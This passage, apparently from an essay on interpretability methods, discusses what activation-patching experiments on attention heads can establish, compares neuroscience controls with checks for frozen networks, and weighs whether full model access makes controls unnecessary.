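The six additions lead to several different claims about the head, and each claim needs its own evidence. Joshi and colleagues apply the reasoning from their refusal example to patching one head in the two-name task. If the patch changes the answer, the head matters under the conditions tested, but other paths through the model may be able to do the same job. If a classifier can read the name from the head's output, that is even weaker evidence, because the model may never use that information.

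Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how closely researchers follow such distinctions. About 54% used terms that readers could take to mean more than the method had established, typically ones like "encodes", "stores" and "the circuit". The figure falls to 47% without the cases that rest only on conventional phrases.

In this pilot study, a language model did the main classification. Seven models later classified the same claims and agreed only moderately on how strong each one was. The classification ignored hedges, such as the "may" in "may encode". The study therefore measures how readers might understand the wording and does not estimate how many findings are wrong.

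If all the tests succeeded, the researcher could replace "this attention head carries the subject's name" with a longer claim that another laboratory could check in full, such as "In five small models trained from different seeds, we found a head whose value at the last token, when copied from one prompt into another, shifts the answer towards the subject's name in the first prompt. The shift is larger than for other heads, appears in all six sentence structures we tested, and does not affect who received the thanks."

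### Precautions that change or disappear

Many neuroscience controls deal with side effects of the tools. Several of these are unnecessary in a patching study because the model's weights are frozen, but others still apply in a different form.

| Precaution with animals or patients | Patching a network with frozen weights |
|---|---|
| Shine light on animals without an opsin to measure the effect of heat | Unnecessary, because a patch does not heat or otherwise disturb the parts around it |
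| Perform sham surgery to measure damage from the operation | Unnecessary for damage; a related software check is to replace an activation with its own value, which should change nothing |
| Wait days for connected regions to recover | Pointless, because the same patched run gives the same result next week |
| Mix trials to balance thirst, fatigue and practice | Unnecessary for separate runs, though both runs should use the same software, hardware and batch size |
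| Record nearby cells to see how far silencing spread | Unnecessary for finding out which values changed; the researcher should check instead whether the inserted value is unusual in its new surroundings |
| Score behaviour without knowing which animals were treated | Still useful when people or another model judge written answers |

As described earlier, recovery matters again when training continues after a removal, and so does balancing trials when an agent's first run affects its second.

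Replacing an activation with its own value as a check takes one extra run and detects many kinds of programming errors, such as patching the wrong layer's output into a head or converting numbers to a lower precision.

### Does full access make the other controls unnecessary?

Researchers who study networks arguably need much less of this caution than neuroscientists do, because control groups and randomisation are largely ways of coping with missing information. Mueller notes that causal comparisons are hard to obtain in a clinical trial but easy in a network. On this view, researchers don't need to sample random heads if they can test every head, or use a control group if they can rerun the same prompt.

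Two runs are enough to establish a narrow claim, such as that a certain patch changes the answer from "Anna" to "Clara" on one prompt. Joshi and colleagues argue that even such a claim, about what would have happened in a particular run, also requires a model of the hidden factors behind that run, which ordinary patching lacks. But no hidden factors remain when a researcher can replay the run exactly. Their objection is stronger when the claim mentions "the subject's name", because no single number in the network has that label.

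Access to the model can also remove sampling error from a somewhat broader claim. One hundred names and ten templates give 100 × 99 × 10 = 99,000 prompts with two different names. A researcher could test the head on all of them and would then need no fresh prompts to support a claim about that list. Most claims about language models, however, concern sentences that nobody has listed, so they still depend on a sample.

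The studies in this section test the argument well because the researchers had full access. Wang and Veitch could read and change every head in Alpaca-7B, but their first comparison still made 16 heads look special when they were not. Access to GPT-J did not make tracing a good guide to editing, and Jonas and Kording's complete set of lesions did not explain how their chip works. Each case lacked a comparison that could have separated two explanations, and researchers have to think of such a comparison before access can help them run it.

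Access to a model's internals makes most of these comparisons practical. Testing all 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 original prompts, each paired with three different second prompts, takes 864,000 patched runs per model. That is manageable for a small model, whereas a neuroscientist would need more animals and more years than any laboratory has to run the same controls. Comparing models trained from other seeds takes much more computing because those models have to be trained. Even complete knowledge of one network's weights doesn't reveal what training would have produced from a different seed.
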